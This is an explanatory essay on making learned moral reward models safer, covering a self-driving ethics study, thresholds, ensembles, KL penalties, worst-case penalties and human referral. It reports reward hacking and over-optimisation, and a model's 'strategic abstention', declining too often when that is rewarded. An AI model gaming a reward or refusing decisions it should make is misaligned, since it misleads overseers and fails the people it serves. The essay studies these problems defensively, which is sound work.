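*The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, August 2026) proposed a learned moral reward for self-driving cars. The system would take over only when braking could no longer prevent a collision, and would then choose whether to stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. Two people with no training in ethics judged which trajectory in each pair was more ethical. A reward model learned from their labels with the pairwise logistic loss, and a driving policy trained on a reward that gave this model's score a weight of 0.7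 and basic safety rules a weight of 0.3.

The researchers tested the policy on 200 situations, 40 of them held out. Each situation was described by a list of 40 numbers, such as speed and the number of pedestrians in each path, and required a single choice. Under their utilitarian rule, the correct choice was the action that hit the fewest pedestrians. The policy made that choice in 42.5 percent of the held-out situations when it used the learned reward, while accuracy without the reward peaked at 90.3 percent. The researchers only propose having the policy drive in a simulator and eventually on roads.

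Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the two raters preferred inaction or self-sacrifice to saving the most people, and that the policy learned this preference accurately. That may be part of the explanation, but a training failure seems at least as likely. The policy never swerved left, which was the correct answer in half of the 200 situations, but it did swerve right, and a preference for inaction or self-sacrifice doesn't obviously distinguish between the two. The comparison also favours the version without the learned reward, because that version's training reward and the test both came from the researchers' rules. The results also can't show what people in general prefer, because there were only two raters.

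### The best of several wrong acts

A system that always takes the highest-scoring option will act even when every option on its list is wrong. Suppose a debt-collection program can threaten the debtor, threaten the debtor's children or forge a court order. Judges may agree that threatening the debtor is the least bad, and the score will correctly put it first, but that doesn't make the threat permissible. A positive score wouldn't either, because, as Pukdee and colleagues note, the scores are fixed only up to a constant, so the same number could be added to all of them without changing the ranking.

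Developers sometimes fix the constant by convention. Gao and colleagues shift each reward model so that the starting chatbot's average answer scores zero. A positive score then means an answer is better than that average, but the answer could still be bad if the average is bad.

One remedy is to include a *reference option* in the comparisons, such as taking no action, and to let the system act only when its best option scores higher than the reference by a set margin. The reference has to appear in comparisons for each kind of dilemma, or its score may not be comparable with the others. It also has to suit the dilemma. Doing nothing is a reasonable reference for the debt collector, but not for someone watching a child drown, because almost any half-hearted rescue attempt would beat it, even if the attempt wasn't good enough. The alternative is to ask judges directly whether acts are acceptable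 and set the threshold where their answers change.

Maximising weakens any threshold, so the threshold has to be higher when a system considers more options. Suppose 100 acts are all unacceptable, with true scores $2s$ below the threshold. Each has only a 2 percent chance of scoring above the threshold by luck, but the chance that at least one does is 90 percent. Raising the threshold by $1.3s$ reduces this chance to about 5 percent, but an acceptable act with a true score $s$ above the original threshold then passes only 38 percent of the time.

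### Cautious scores

Another approach is to lower uncertain scores. A developer can train several scoring functions, called an *ensemble*, and subtract a multiple of the spread in their scores from the average. Suppose a familiar act averages 1.5 with a spread of 0.2, and an unfamiliar one averages 2.5 with a spread of 1. Subtracting twice the spread gives 1.1 and 0.5, so the system chooses the familiar act.

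Averaging five functions with independent errors would cut the standard deviation of the error by 55 percent. But functions trained on the same labels tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five functions cuts it by 23 percent, and averaging any number can't cut it by more than 29 percent. Shared mistakes also don't show up in the spread of the functions' scores. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which ensembles or pessimistic adjustments reduced over-optimisation. One of them, from 2023, found that ensembles, in the words of its title, "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

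*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) detects unfamiliar answers without an ensemble. It trains a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, then lowers the score of answers that look atypical. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, ordinary best-of-n accuracy rose and then fell as the number of answers grew, while the cautious version kept improving. Maths answers are right or wrong, so this result may not carry over to moral choices, where an admirable act could lose points for being strange. Even in maths, a method can be too cautious, and the paper criticises an earlier one for rejecting better answers that were only slightly unusual.

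### Limits on new behaviour

Developers can keep the same score but limit how far it moves the system from its usual behaviour. A common method penalises the KL divergence from the starting model. The ideal result multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is its score and $\beta$ sets how strongly the score counts, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a terrible answer starts with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the score mistakenly places it 5 points above every other answer. Its probability rises to 1.5 percent with $\beta = 1$ and to 69 percent with $\beta = 2$. The penalty protects against such errors only if it is strong, but a strong penalty also preserves the starting model's bad behaviour.

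In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked no better than stopping training early, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. A small divergence doesn't guarantee safety either. In *Better Call Reward*, accuracy on a smaller test fell from 50 to 33 percent between training steps 15 and 45, while the divergence was still below 0.01.

Fresh labels make it easier to stop in time. Developers can ask people to judge the options the system now favours, retrain the scoring function and continue. This corrects the scores that maximising has inflated. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same amount of training into $k$ rounds raises the true score in proportion to $\log k$. Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from eight to sixteen. The review *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports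 diminishing gains from repeated retraining.

### Penalties on the worst outcomes

A system can have a high average score and still make a few disastrous decisions. Suppose one system scores 1 on 95 decisions and −9 on the other five, for an average of 0.5, and another scores 0.4 on every decision. Maximising the average favours the first system. Adding even a tenth of each system's average score on its worst 5 percent of decisions reverses the order, giving −0.4 for the first and 0.44 for the second.

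In *Expected Moral Shortfall for Ethical Competence in Decision-making Models*, Aijaz, Mutharaju and Kumar (2026) add a penalty for the morally worst decisions to a neural network's loss function. They borrow the idea from finance, where banks measure their expected loss in the worst cases. A setting $\theta$ determines what share of decisions counts as the worst.

| Penalty | Accuracy on university admissions | Accuracy on loan approvals |
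|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3% | 91.9% |
| $\theta = 0.05$ | 97.4% | 91.0% |
| $\theta = 0.08$ | 94.1% | 89.0% |
| $\theta = 1$ | 58.2% | 79.5% |

A light penalty lowered accuracy by about one point. The results don't measure how bad the worst decisions were with and without the penalty, so they don't show whether the method helps. The printed formula also seems wrong, because lowering its threshold always lowers the penalty, so it doesn't pick out the worst cases. Aijaz and colleagues also built the moral score by hand from features such as test results and income, rather than learning it from judgments.

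A learned score would add a further difficulty, because the penalty can only discourage terrible acts that receive low scores. If an error gives a terrible act an acceptable score, the act never enters the worst 5 percent.

### Referring the choice to a person

A system can also hand over the most uncertain choices to a person. It might do so when the best option falls short of the acceptability threshold, when the models in an ensemble give conflicting scores, or when the top two scores are close. Checking only for close scores is unreliable, because a badly overrated act can outscore the others by a wide margin.

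Little direct evidence shows how well referral works for moral scores. The closest evidence comes from *Consistency Is Not Validity*, in which a language model compared pairs of arguments in both orders. A pair counted as undecided if the model called a tie or changed its answer when the order changed. Measured against human ratings of argument quality, a small version of the model left 33.5 percent of pairs undecided and agreed with people on 78.5 percent of the rest. A larger version left 10.7 percent undecided and agreed on 80.4 percent of the rest. On the pairs people found closest, the small version agreed with them on only 55 percent of those it decided, so a consistent answer did not justify skipping referral.

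Referring decisions to people can take too much of their time, and a system can use it to avoid decisions it should make. After training on its own judgments, the small version left 47.3 percent of pairs undecided, and on the pairs it could decide both before and after training, it agreed with people no more than before. If a reward makes declining to answer safer than answering, a system may learn to decline too often. *Better Call Reward* calls its legal model's behaviour "strategic abstention". Referral also delays the decision. A kidney exchange can wait a day for a committee, but the system that Mbrice and colleagues propose would have no time to consult anyone, because it would act when it is already too late to brake.
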